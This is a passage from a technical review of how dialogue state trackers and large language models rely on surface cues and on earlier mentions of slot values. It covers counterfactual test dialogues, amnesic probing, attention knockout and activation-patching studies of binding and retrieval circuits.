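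Ravuru and Srivastava used a language model to propose 625 patterns from examples without labels. They removed duplicates and faulty programs, tested whether each remaining pattern was associated with a label in one part of the data, and repeated the test on another part. They kept the ten best patterns. These tests showed only that the patterns were associated with labels in the data, and a model trained on the data might still ignore them.

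*UNMASK* next looked at examples in which the cue is present but its usual label is wrong. A model that relies on the cue should give that label wrongly more often there than when the cue is absent. In dialogue, the cue might be the word "actually" and its usual label "the user has changed a value". In an invented example, a tracker wrongly changes a value in 60 of 200 turns such as "Actually, the north is fine", and in 50 of 1,000 turns that contain neither the word nor a change. The error rates are 30% and 5%, far too different to be due to chance. All ten patterns in the paper passed this screening on both models.

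The difference in error rates is only a correlation. Turns with "actually" may be longer or more complicated, which might be why the tracker makes more mistakes in them. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore had GPT-4o rewrite examples to remove the pattern but keep the relation between the sentences, and a second language model checked the meaning. In the dialogue example, "Actually, the north is fine" would become "The north is fine". If the probability of the wrong change falls, the tracker was probably using the word.

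Nine of the ten patterns passed this last test on BERT and six on RoBERTa. Removing shared words between the two sentences lowered the probability of "implies" by 11 to 15 percentage points, and removing negation from the second sentence lowered the probability of "contradicts" by about 8. The pattern with the strongest association in the data failed on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that models need not use a strong correlation, but the test may have had too little data, since the pattern occurs in only 1% of the relevant examples. Removing it still lowered the probability by 7 points on average, about as much as for some patterns that passed.

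The procedure also gave a sensible negative result on movie reviews. It found words such as "excellent" that were strongly associated with a label, but removing them while keeping the meaning barely changed the predictions. In a manual check of 100 rewrites, 94 kept the right label. A rewrite can still change things besides the cue, and the researchers often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effects are upper limits for each pattern. Short programs cannot detect cues that depend on meaning, such as topic.

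### What changed dialogues did to older trackers

Possible surface cues in MultiWOZ are easy to find. Qian, Beirami and colleagues (2021) found in *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ* that "cambridge" is the destination in about half of the dialogues about train travel, although there are 13 possible destinations. In one conversation, a user gave only the day of travel, and SimpleTOD added Cambridge as the destination even though nobody had mentioned it. The test set has the same bias, so a tracker that guesses Cambridge will often be right.

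In *Robust Task-Oriented Dialogue Generation with Contrastive Pre-training and Adversarial Filtering*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained SimpleTOD on full dialogues and on versions reduced to frequent phrases such as "I need to". The two resulting models were almost equally good at naming the right restaurants, trains and other entities in their replies, with F1 scores of 35.8 and 34.3. The frequent phrases are evidently enough for a model to predict a good part of the answers. The model trained on full dialogues doesn't necessarily rely on them, because it had better information available. Both scores are low, so much of what the full dialogues contain may have gone unused.

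Changing the test dialogues gives more direct evidence. *CoCo* (Li, Yavuz and colleagues, 2020) generated new user turns for existing conversations. A program dropped, added or replaced some of the values that the user gives in a turn. A language model then wrote an utterance to match, and two filters rejected utterances that left out a value or mentioned an extra slot. The new turns contained values absent from the training data and slot combinations rare in it, such as a type of food with the number of guests. In the hardest version, TRADE's joint goal accuracy fell from 49.4% to 18.6%. The turns in which the user adds nothing new would alone have given it a score of 13.8%.

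In *Counterfactual Matters*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) replaced values throughout the conversation and kept the rest of the wording. For example, "I would like a taxi to Pizza Hut" might become "I would like a taxi to Cineworld Cinema", and they changed the label to match. When they replaced every value they could, the accuracy of the tracker MERET fell from 50.9% to 16.3%, and the accuracy of two other trackers fell by similar amounts. Qian and colleagues also replaced names and places, with values from the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, and the accuracy of a tracker based on the language model BART fell from 56.0% to 27.0%.

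Kim, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Oh My Mistake!*, tested how trackers handle changes of mind. They ended each dialogue with an extra turn in which the user corrects an earlier value, as in "Wait, it might be better to change taxi leave at to 15:00." The sentence names the domain, the slot and the new value, so the trackers didn't need a subtle understanding of language.

| What changed in the test dialogues | Tracker | Original | Changed |
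|---|---|---|---|
| New values and rare combinations (Li and colleagues) | TRADE | 49.4% | 18.6% |
| All replaceable values (Huang and colleagues) | MERET | 50.9% | 16.3% |
| Names and places from another dataset (Qian and colleagues) | DST-BART | 56.0% | 27.0% |
| One correction added at the end (Kim and colleagues) | Transformer-DST | 54.5% | 49.8% |

The last drop is small partly because only the added turns are new. MultiWOZ dialogues have about seven user turns, so roughly one turn in eight is a correction. If the tracker did as well as before on the original turns, it got fewer than a fifth of the corrections right. The last turn would be hard even without a correction, because the state is longest there. But in the errors that Kim and colleagues show, the old departure time or place is still in the state, as expected when a tracker misses a correction.

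*MoNET* (2022) calls this tendency "state momentum" and describes it in trackers that take their previous state as input. Kim and colleagues' trackers did relatively well when the user changed a value and then changed it back, because a tracker that ignores both changes ends up with the right value.

### What explains the drops

The drops are large partly because the metric counts a state as right only if every value in it is right. Suppose a state has five values and the tracker's errors are independent. If each value is right 87% of the time, the whole state is right 50% of the time. If each is right 70% of the time, the whole state is right only 17% of the time. A much smaller decline in each slot can therefore produce a fall like MERET's. The per-slot errors that Huang and colleagues report are consistent with this. Of the 15 slots they plotted, the train departure station had the largest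 increase in errors, from 2.6% to 20.7%.

Memorized values explain some of the errors. SimpleTOD's unprompted "cambridge" is hard to explain otherwise, and DST-BART also produced names from its training data that weren't in the altered conversations. The overlap between training and test data would have hidden this memorization, since more than 95% of the names and places in the test dialogues that Li and colleagues examined also occur in training. But a tracker can fail on an unfamiliar hotel name without having memorized a particular alternative. It might copy only part of the name or leave the slot empty, and neither mistake would show that it relied on a cue.

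Annotation errors affect the scores but do not explain the drops well. Qian and colleagues found inconsistent labels in more than 70% of dialogues, mostly for names that the assistant had proposed. After they corrected the labels and retrained DST-BART, its accuracy rose from 56.0% on version 2.2 to 67.4%. But the same errors also lower the starting scores in the experiments with changed dialogues. In *CoCo*, human judges found that 96% to 99% of the new turns matched their labels, compared with 85% of the original turns, so the cleaner labels should have raised the scores.

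Judges considered 82% of the turns with rare combinations human-like, compared with 87% of the originals. This difference in naturalness is too small to account for a drop of 31 points. Li and colleagues also paraphrased the original turns by translating them into German and back, and accuracy fell by at most 2 points. This suggests that new wording alone was not the main problem, although translation changes wording too mildly to prove that the trackers can handle any phrasing. Unnatural dialogue is a more serious concern with *Oh My Mistake!*, in which users often thank the assistant and say they need nothing else before suddenly correcting a value in database-like language.

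Huang and colleagues blame distribution shift, meaning that the test data no longer resemble the training data. In their experiment, the share of "cambridge" among departure stations fell from 47% to 4%, and the F1 score for this value fell from 0.96 to 0.32. The trackers had seen "cambridge" thousands of times, so unfamiliarity can't explain the drop. We would expect this drop if the trackers kept answering "cambridge" when users named other stations. But F1 also falls when a value becomes rare, because there are fewer correct answers to offset the same number of false alarms, so we can't separate the two effects using F1 alone.

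Retraining supports the view that the problem lay in the training data. Li and colleagues added dialogues of the new kind to the training data, with different values from those in the test. The tracker TripPy's accuracy on the hardest version then rose from 35.5% to 56.2%, not far below the 61.3% it had first scored on the original dialogues. In *Oh My Mistake!*, training with corrections in 70% of the dialogues raised Transformer-DST's accuracy from 49.8% to 52.3%. By the same calculation as before, it then got more than a third of the corrections right. The trackers could therefore learn much of what they had lacked, though they may also have learned the style of the new dialogues.

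A tracker can fail under distribution shift because it relies on cues. One that relied on how often each station appeared would fail as soon as the frequencies changed, while one that copied the station the user named would be unaffected by how common it was. If a tracker answers "cambridge" much more often than other stations when the user has named somewhere else, it is using the frequency as a cue, but if its mistakes are scattered, it is more likely to have trouble with unfamiliar values. Joint goal accuracy doesn't distinguish these error patterns, and apart from a few examples, the experiments report mainly how often the trackers were wrong.

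*Know thy strengths*, which compared trackers on a collection of such tests, found that trackers that generate values handle varied language better, but unseen names worse, than trackers that mark values in the conversation. One tracker's drop in performance is therefore a poor estimate of another's.

This applies even more to today's large models. The older trackers learned from MultiWOZ's own labels, and two of them, SimpleTOD and DST-BART, had only 117 million and 400 million parameters. A general-purpose model given only a prompt is probably less biased toward Cambridge, although it may have been trained on the public dialogues. It can still rely on other cues, as Qwen2.5-7B apparently did on most of Dokme and Heck's counterfactual pairs. The scores don't show which words it relied on, but attribution on the pairs it got wrong would be a good way to find candidates.

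## Testing whether earlier mentions influence the answer

A probe can read "north" from the model's representation of that word long after the user has asked for the centre instead, and attribution may suggest that the word influenced a later search. To test this, researchers change the information that later tokens receive from the word and rerun the model. If the search and its probability stay the same, the word made no difference, even if a probe can easily read it.

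### Removing information from the hidden states

A probe can read information that the model doesn't use, because later layers don't respond to everything in a hidden state. Suppose a hidden state contains one number for the area and another for the price range, and every later layer multiplies the area number by zero. A probe could read the area perfectly, but changing that number wouldn't affect the output.

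A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the right one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a test with many competing values in which a probe on the final layer found the right answer in 74% of the cases where the model chose a wrong one. In those cases, the model may have ignored the right answer, or it may have used it but given more weight to something else.

A more direct test comes from Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*: remove the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They first train a linear probe for a property such as part of speech. If the probe reads the property along a direction w, they replace each hidden state h with

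h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w.

Since w · h′ = 0, this probe can no longer distinguish the words. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so they train one on the altered vectors, remove its direction too, and repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. The model then continues its computation from the altered vectors.

The experiment removed directions from BERT's final layer, which BERT uses to predict the word at each position. The input words were not masked, so BERT predicted 94% of them correctly before any removal. Because any large change to a hidden state can reduce accuracy, the control removed the same number of random directions.

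| Property | Probe accuracy | Words named correctly after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Whether a phrase starts here | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe identified phrase starts far more accurately than guessing, which would be right 59% of the time, yet removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. BERT may have used it in earlier layers and no longer needed it in the last. In a second experiment, Elazar and colleagues hid the words BERT had to predict, and removing phrase boundaries then lowered its accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removing a property hurt BERT's performance, although six are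 too few to establish a general rule.

The method can remove too much information. To remove information about 45 parts of speech, the original experiment removed 585 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and had to remove 765. Removing as many random directions hurt performance even more. They then removed only the 45 directions given by the differences between the classes' average vectors. This lowered accuracy to 65%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 94%. So BERT does use part of speech, but much of the original drop in accuracy probably came from losing other information.

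Newer models also show a difference between the information a probe can read and the information the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for true and false statements in Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks hidden states into many simpler features. Removing features important to both the probe and the model's output changed up to 27% of the outputs. Removing equally large sets of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

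Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property at a given layer. It doesn't distinguish between a value's separate mentions in a conversation, so testing whether "north" in the first turn influences the answer requires intervening on that word.

### Blocking attention to a mention

One such intervention is attention knockout, which *Map the Flow* (2025) credits to Geva and colleagues in 2023. It sets a token's score in an attention head to minus infinity, which makes the token's weight zero. The remaining weights must add to one, so the head redistributes the attention to other tokens, as *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) notes. If a head gives "centre" a weight of 0.5, "north" 0.2 and everything else 0.3, blocking "centre" doubles the weight of the competing area, "north", to 0.4 and raises everything else to 0.6.

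Dokme and Heck used this method on the words in which a user had stated a value. They prevented every later token from attending to those words, in every layer and head, because information can also reach the decision site indirectly, for example through the full stop after "centre". They tested each of their eight models on about 1,190 cases in which the user had stated the value at least three turns earlier and the assistant had not repeated it.

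The models chose the correct value in 47.3% to 60.5% of cases without the block and in 20.2% to 23.9% with it. Some of the remaining correct choices may have been guesses at common values, and in others the user may have repeated the value. As controls, the researchers blocked equally long stretches of text in the same user turn, in another turn and at a random place in the prompt. None of these changed accuracy by more than 0.7 percentage points.

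The block mainly affected values. In at least 98% of cases, it did not change what probes at the decision site predicted about whether a slot was constrained, and their predictions of the domain and the requested information changed even less. The models apparently still represented that the user had constrained the area, but could no longer retrieve which area.

The experiment shows that the models depend on the original mention, but not how its information reaches the answer. A model might retrieve the value directly when it writes the search, or pass it along through several later tokens, and the block prevents both. The block also disrupts anything else the model would have computed from the mention at later tokens. The control stretches are as long as the mention but probably receive less attention, so blocking them redistributes less attention.

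### Replacing one value with another

If a mention matters because of the value it contains, replacing that value should change the answer to match. Dokme and Heck copied each dialogue but gave the same slot a different value with the same number of tokens, such as "south" instead of "north". They ran the model on the copy and saved the hidden states at "south" from an early layer. Then they ran the model on the original dialogue, with its text unchanged, and replaced the hidden states at "north" with the saved ones.

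They measured the model's preference with a log-probability margin, the log-probability of the substituted value minus that of the original. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average margin rose from −4.2, which favours the original value, to +4.4. The average margin changed from negative to positive in all eight models, with shifts of 6.55 to 14.22. With natural logarithms, even the smallest shift multiplies the odds in favour of the substituted value by about 700.

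The models' written answers changed too. They gave the substituted value in 9% to 12% of cases before the intervention and 58% to 67% after it, about as often as they had given the original value without the intervention. The substitute therefore worked nearly as well as a real mention.

The researchers also tried a random vector of the same size, the hidden states of an unrelated value, and the correct substitute in the wrong place, next to the mention. All three weakened the preference for the original value, but none reversed it. The reversal therefore depends on both the content and its position, although any disturbance to the model causes part of the shift.

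Interventions of this kind can put a model into states it would never reach on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the natural states fill a circle of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) produces (r, r), which lies outside the circle. Such a state may be harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it may also activate pathways that are normally inactive and produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

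Dokme and Heck replaced whole vectors with ones the model had computed for a nearly identical dialogue, which should cause less of this problem than mixing coordinates would. As a side effect, the readings for other slots' values still changed in 6% to 9% of cases. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) also mentions self-repair, where later parts of a network compensate for a change, so an intervention can make a mention look less important than it normally is.

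### The same mention in two dialogues

Neither experiment distinguishes current values from superseded ones. To compare the two kinds of value, Dokme and Heck wrote 214 pairs of dialogues. In a typical pair, the user asks for a cheap restaurant, gives an area, and then asks for an expensive restaurant instead. In the last turn, the user confirms the change in one dialogue and withdraws it in the other, so "cheap" is superseded in the first and current in the second.

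The two dialogues are identical up to the last turn, so the causal mask guarantees that the hidden states at "cheap" are identical too. If blocking the word has a different effect in each dialogue, the difference must come from how the model uses those states later.

Write H for the dialogue, v1 for the first value and v2 for the second. The margin is

z(H) = log P(v1 | H) − log P(v2 | H),

and the effect of blocking the first mention is

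Δ = z(H with v1 blocked) − z(H).

A negative Δ means the mention supported its own value. In the restaurant dialogue, v1 would be "north" and v2 would be "centre". The table gives invented probabilities for a version in which the user switches back to "north" and one in which the user confirms "centre".

| Last turn | "North" mention | P(north) | P(centre) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the north | visible | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.08 |
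| Keep the north | blocked | 0.02 | 0.80 | −3.69 |
| Confirm the centre | visible | 0.10 | 0.80 | −2.08 |
| Confirm the centre | blocked | 0.01 | 0.80 | −4.38 |

Here Δ is −5.77 when "north" is current and −2.30 when it is superseded. The superseded mention still has some influence, keeping the probability of the north at 10% instead of 1%, but the model chooses the centre either way.

In the real experiment, Δ averaged −14.66 when the value was current and −6.31 when it was superseded. Blocking random text of the same length had almost no effect. The last column of the next table gives a separate measure based on the models' choices.

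| Model | Δ when current | Δ when superseded | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −19.0 | −6.6 | +0.860 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −10.5 | −5.2 | +0.561 |
| Mistral 7B | −14.1 | −7.2 | +0.612 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −19.0 | −11.0 | +0.051 |
| Mistral Small 24B | −9.0 | −6.3 | +0.692 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −12.1 | −4.4 | +0.701 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −20.7 | −4.6 | +0.519 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −12.9 | −5.3 | +0.659 |

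The superseded mention kept a substantial influence in every model, so none of them works like a tracker that overwrites old values.

The smaller influence after a change is harder to interpret. Blocking the only mention of the north makes "north" an unlikely answer in both dialogues, whatever the last turn says. If the two blocked margins are about equal, the difference between the two values of Δ is close to the difference between the unblocked margins. In the invented example, the unblocked margins differ by 4.16 and the blocked ones by 0.69. Most of the difference in Δ therefore reflects the model favouring the north more strongly when the user asks to keep it. To do this, the model must respond to the last turn, but it need not mark earlier mentions as valid or invalid.

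Blocking the mention of a different constraint, such as the area in a dialogue about price, affected the two dialogues of a pair differently by 0.1 to 10.1 units, depending on the model. For random text, the difference was below 0.1. Dokme and Heck don't treat the other constraint as a neutral control because it is real task content. Still, the result means that the models' response to the last turn can depend on more than the two competing values.

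### From the margin to the choice

A margin can change a great deal without changing which value the model prefers. Dokme and Heck therefore also recorded whether the model favoured the currently valid value. Let L be the fall in the share of correct choices after a block. Their measure is

D is L for the mention minus L for random text when the mention is current, minus the same difference when the mention is superseded.

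In the invented example, blocking "north" turns a correct choice into a wrong one when "north" is the current value and changes nothing when it has been superseded. If random text has no effect, D = (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1. The measured values of D ranged from 0.051 to 0.860, averaged 0.582, and were clearly above zero in all eight models.

Dokme and Heck conclude that a mention affects the choice more while its value is valid. However, a positive D is weak evidence that a model tracks validity, because a model that always favours the first value and ignores the last turn gets the highest possible score, 2. Blocking the first mention makes this model choose the second value, which is wrong when the first value is current (L = 1) and right when the first value has been superseded (L = −1). A model that always favours the second value scores 0, and one that follows the last turn perfectly scores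 1, as in the example.

This may also explain the low score of OLMo 2 7B, whose margins changed as much as those of Qwen2.5-7B. If it already favoured the second value in most dialogues, blocking the first could change few of its choices. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an extreme example of how choices alone can mislead. In it, a model always picks the first of two options, but its score for the second is enough to identify the right one. The margin would show this information even though the choice never changes.

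### How influence changes after an update

Dokme and Heck also tracked the influence of the old and new mentions in the turns after a user changed a value. They blocked the original mention of the old value and measured how much support that value lost, then did the same for the new value. The new mention's advantage is how much more support the new value lost than the old one.

| Model | Turn of the change | 1 turn later | 2 turns later | 4 turns later |
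|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +16.6 | +1.5 | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +8.6 | −0.2 | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| Mistral 7B | +14.3 | +0.6 | −0.8 | −1.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +8.4 | −1.7 | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +9.1 | +1.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | +8.7 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +19.2 | +3.1 | +1.7 | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +9.3 | +1.4 | +0.4 | −0.6 |

The new mention had a large advantage at first, but most of it disappeared within one turn. After four turns, four models showed no clear difference, and the other four depended more on the old mention. Blocking the old mention still lowered the support for its value by 4.7 to 11.6 units, while blocking random text changed it by less than 0.1.

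The experiment doesn't show that the models gradually return to the old value, because the researchers blocked only the original mentions. If the assistant replies "I'll look in the centre", the model can get the area from that reply, so blocking the user's own words has less effect even though the model relies on the centre as much as before. Such replies would also explain why the advantage falls so sharply after one turn.

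The model can strongly prefer the new value even when the number in the table is negative. Suppose the margin is −6, where negative values favour the centre. Blocking "north" moves it to −11, so the old mention contributed 5 units, and blocking "centre" moves it to −3, so the new one contributed 3. The new mention's advantage is 3 − 5 = −2, but the model favours the centre in all three runs.

The table also doesn't follow the same set of changes from column to column. The number of cases falls from 727 at the turn of the change to 334 four turns later, because many conversations had ended or no longer met the conditions. The conversations that remain may differ from the others in length or difficulty.

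### When old values reach the answer

A mention of a value that was later replaced could influence the model's answer probabilities without ever causing a wrong answer. Experiments that change only the text show that old values influence the answer, and these experiments avoid the unnatural internal states that blocking and substitution can create.

Guo and colleagues repeatedly assigned new values to a variable and asked Qwen2.5-7B for the latest. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of that variable. Length alone did not cause the errors, because the model was nearly perfect on equally long prompts without reassignments. In another test, they used dialogues in which the user mentions an old preference again and explicitly describes it as past. Moving this mention closer to the question, while keeping the messages otherwise the same, raised the share of answers with an old value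 from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no old values in either version of the dialogues, but it did give some in the first test after 64 reassignments.

Earlier information also seems to interfere with later information more than the reverse. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found this in all 39 models tested and reports that wrong answers often came from the beginning of the sequence. Guo and colleagues instead found more errors with recent outdated values, which they attributed to a different test procedure. The number of updates may also matter. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), wrong answers first clustered near the latest value, then shifted to much older ones as updates accumulated.

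People looking for a restaurant rarely change the area dozens of times, so the value just replaced is probably the most likely to interfere with the current one. Dokme and Heck found direct evidence of such interference in simulated conversations. Blocking the replaced mention corrected some of the searches that had used an old value.

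## Finding the attention heads that retrieve the current value

Blocking all attention to a mention can show that a search depends on it, but not which parts of the model bring the value to the search. Gemma 2 9B has 672 attention heads, and perhaps only a few dozen of them help it choose "centre" over "north". To find such heads, researchers copy the output of one head at a time from one run of the model into another, a method called activation patching. They have used it mainly on short stories and puzzles about boxes, so the results are only indirect evidence about task-oriented dialogue.

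### How activation patching works

Suppose the assistant asks the user to confirm the switch from the north to the centre. In dialogue A the user replies "Yes, make the change", and in dialogue B "No, undo the change". Both prompts end with "area:", so the next word should be "centre" in A and "north" in B. The measure is again the log-probability margin,

m = log p(centre) − log p(north).

The procedure is then as follows.

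1. Run the model on A, record m(A), and save the output of every attention head at the last token.
2. Run the model on B and record m(B).
3. Run B again, but replace one head's output with the saved output from A. The later layers continue from the altered hidden state and give a new value, m(patched).
4. Compute the recovery, (m(patched) − m(B)) / (m(A) − m(B)).
5. Repeat this for every head and for many pairs of dialogues, and keep the heads with the highest average recovery. Together they form a candidate circuit.
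6. Test the circuit on new dialogues. Replace the output of every other head with its average over many inputs, and check whether the model still chooses the right area.

Suppose m(A) is 3 and m(B) is −3. If copying one head's output raises m from −3 to 1.5, the recovery is 4.5/6, or 75%, and the model now favours the centre although the user asked to undo the change. If copying another head's output raises m only to −2.9, the recovery is about 2%.

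Researchers also patch in the opposite direction. *HydraHead* (2026) describes replacing a component in a run that gives the right answer and measuring how much that answer's score drops. A large drop shows that the model relies on the component, but a small drop may only mean that another head has the same function. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a full sweep takes one run per component. A faster approximation called attribution patching can identify which components to test exactly.

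Heads also affect the answer through other heads. In path patching, researchers let a head's altered output reach only one later component, while all other components receive their original inputs. This shows which heads pass information to which others.

The results depend on the pair of inputs, because the altered prompt "essentially defines the task", as *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) puts it. With dialogues A and B, heads that respond to "yes" and "no" could score well even if they do nothing when a user says "Actually, make it the centre instead." A head can also score well through generic copying or by tracking position. *Emotion Is Not External Knowledge* (2026) raises this problem for heads that supposedly track a speaker's feelings.

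This pair also cannot show whether a head carries the word "centre" or a pointer to the second area mentioned. A third dialogue, C, can distinguish the two. In it, the user switches from the south to the east and confirms. If a component copied from C into B carries the value, the model should answer "east", which B never mentions. If it carries a pointer to the second area, the model should answer "centre". Several experiments below use this kind of design.

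### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied a simpler problem, in which nothing changes. Their texts state that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then ask for one person's city. The model must keep the pairs apart. They propose that it adds a vector, the binding ID, to the hidden states of both members of a pair:

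state of name e in pair k = f(e) + b(k), and state of country a in pair k = g(a) + c(k).

To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose ID matches his. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA 30B, a 2023 model. They averaged the second country's state minus the first's over 500 samples. The countries cancel out, leaving the difference between the two IDs, c(1) − c(0). Adding this vector at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should swap the IDs, so that the model answers Bangkok for Alice and Paris for Bob.

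Accuracy on the original answers fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Exchanging the names' IDs instead had the same effect, and exchanging both kinds of ID restored accuracy to at least 97%, because the pairs matched again. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. With three pairs, IDs estimated from sentences about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for IDs from the same task and about 30% for no IDs. Feng and Steinhardt found that the model used a different mechanism for one question-answering task, so binding IDs aren't universal.

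In a dialogue about a hotel in the north and a restaurant in the centre, such IDs could tie each area to the right venue. They don't solve the restaurant dialogue, where both areas were given for the same slot of the same restaurant and the model has to determine which one still applies.

An ID that encodes only the order of the pairs also becomes unreliable when there are many pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, patched nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, often using texts with 20 groups of bound words. In Gemma 2 2B, the order of the groups almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. For groups in the middle, the model also used the word in the question to find its partner, or followed a direct pointer to the answer word. A formula combining all three mechanisms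 matched the model's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula using only order scored 0.44, worse than assuming all answers were equally likely. A model may therefore need more than one kind of retrieval in a long conversation with many slots.

### Lookbacks

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces retrieval from start to finish in Llama 3 70B. In each story, two characters each fill a container with a drink, for example Bob with beer and Carla with coffee. The model then has to say what a character believes a container holds. The researchers analysed 80 stories for which the model answered correctly, so their results don't explain its errors.

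A lookback is a mechanism in which the model places two copies of the same reference in different positions. One copy, the address, is stored next to information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, is stored at a later token. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings the stored information forward.

In these stories, the references are ordering IDs, which mark a character, container or drink as the first or second of its kind. Between layers 20 and 34, the words for the characters and containers carry their own IDs. Between layers 33 and 38, the word for each drink carries its own ID and the IDs of its character and container, which serve as its address. The last token gets pointers that match this address from the question, and a first lookback uses them to retrieve the ID of the right drink. A second lookback, between layers 52 and 56, uses that ID to retrieve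 the word "coffee".

The strongest evidence comes from a test like the one with dialogue C. The right answer to the original story was coffee. A second story reversed the order of the characters and used new drinks, and its answer was tea, the first drink mentioned. Prakash and colleagues copied the hidden state of the last token from the second story into the first. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as expected if the state already contained the drink. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is the first drink in the original. At those layers, the copied state must have carried the position of the answer rather than the answer. The researchers report further results for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 405B, which is far larger than most models in this kind of research.

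A lookback suits a model that reads from left to right, because the model can store a drink with its address before the question appears. This also fits the finding that dialogue models represent which slots the user has constrained before the values become readable. But the drinks in these stories never change, so the experiments don't show how a model would retrieve "centre" after a correction.

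### Rebinding after a swap

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied how a model tracks objects that are swapped between boxes. In their example, box R contains a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy. The model then reads an instruction to swap the contents of R and S, and has to answer what R contains. They propose that the model leaves the original bindings alone. When asked about R, it replaces R's binding ID with that of S and uses the new ID to retrieve the sock from its original mention. They call this retrieval-conditioned rebinding.

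Path patching on 100 prompts identified four groups of heads. The first carries information about the swap, the second changes the relevant position, the third uses the result as a pointer, and the fourth retrieves the object. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough for 89% accuracy on 300 new prompts. The full model scored 100%, and random sets of 38 heads scored 34%, which is about chance. Circuits in Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B had 40 to 83 heads and scored 71% to 91%, compared with 34% to 38% for random sets. But in Gemma 2 9B, the right object's average lead over the others fell from 8.9 units in the full model to 2.8 in the circuit, so heads outside the circuit normally contribute too.

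To test for a pointer, Oh and Demberg copied only attention weights from a prompt in which the answer was in another position. With the third group of heads in Gemma 2 9B, this raised the score of the object in that position of the original prompt by 6.79, but raised the score of the other prompt's object by only 0.26. These heads therefore mainly determine the position from which the model retrieves the object.

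The circuits differ in how they match the pointer to the address. Each head computes a query at the current token and a key at every earlier token, and it attends more to tokens whose keys have a larger dot product with the query. Oh and Demberg estimated the vector that separates two binding IDs and added it to the query, to the keys, or to both. Changing only one should direct attention to the wrong binding, while changing both should make them match again and cancel the effect. The table gives the change in the log attention ratio, where positive numbers mean a shift towards the wrong binding.

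| Model | Query changed | Keys changed | Both changed | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +2.66 | +2.08 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.26 | +0.29 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.46 | +1.32 | +1.69 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.18 | +1.20 | +0.98 | +0.17 |

Gemma 2 9B behaves as predicted. Changing the query multiplies the attention ratio by about 14, and changing both the query and the keys cancels the effect. In the Llama models, only changing the keys has much effect. Oh and Demberg conclude that the two families share a strategy but implement it differently. However, the evidence for a Gemma pattern comes mostly from one model, since the effects in Gemma 3 12B are small. The Llama results don't show that the query is unimportant, because attention always depends on both the query and the keys. The query may contain the binding in a form that a difference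 between averages doesn't capture.

In Gemma 2 9B, changing the keys only at the box names shifted attention by 1.92 but changed the answer scores by just 0.04. Both Llama models showed the same pattern. A change in attention does not necessarily change the answer, even inside a circuit that researchers found through interventions.

### Competition between old and new values

After the swap, the rabbit is still in one of the boxes, whereas "north" no longer applies to anything in the restaurant dialogue. Guo and colleagues studied changes like the one in the restaurant dialogue, using text that repeatedly assigns new values to a variable. They took 120 prompts for which Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value and built matching prompts in which the earlier values were assigned to other variables, which the model answered correctly. They then copied parts of the successful runs into the failed ones.

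Replacing the keys of the old values recovered 49% of the difference in answer scores. Replacing the key of the current value made the error worse (−21%). Replacing the whole hidden state in late layers recovered 78%, but replacing it in early and middle layers had no effect. The errors therefore seem to arise in late layers, when old values receive attention that should go to the current one.

Old values can win together even if none of them wins alone. If s(c) is the attention score of the current value and s(1) to s(k) are those of the old ones, the current value's share of their attention is

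exp(s(c)) / ( exp(s(c)) + exp(s(1)) + … + exp(s(k)) ).

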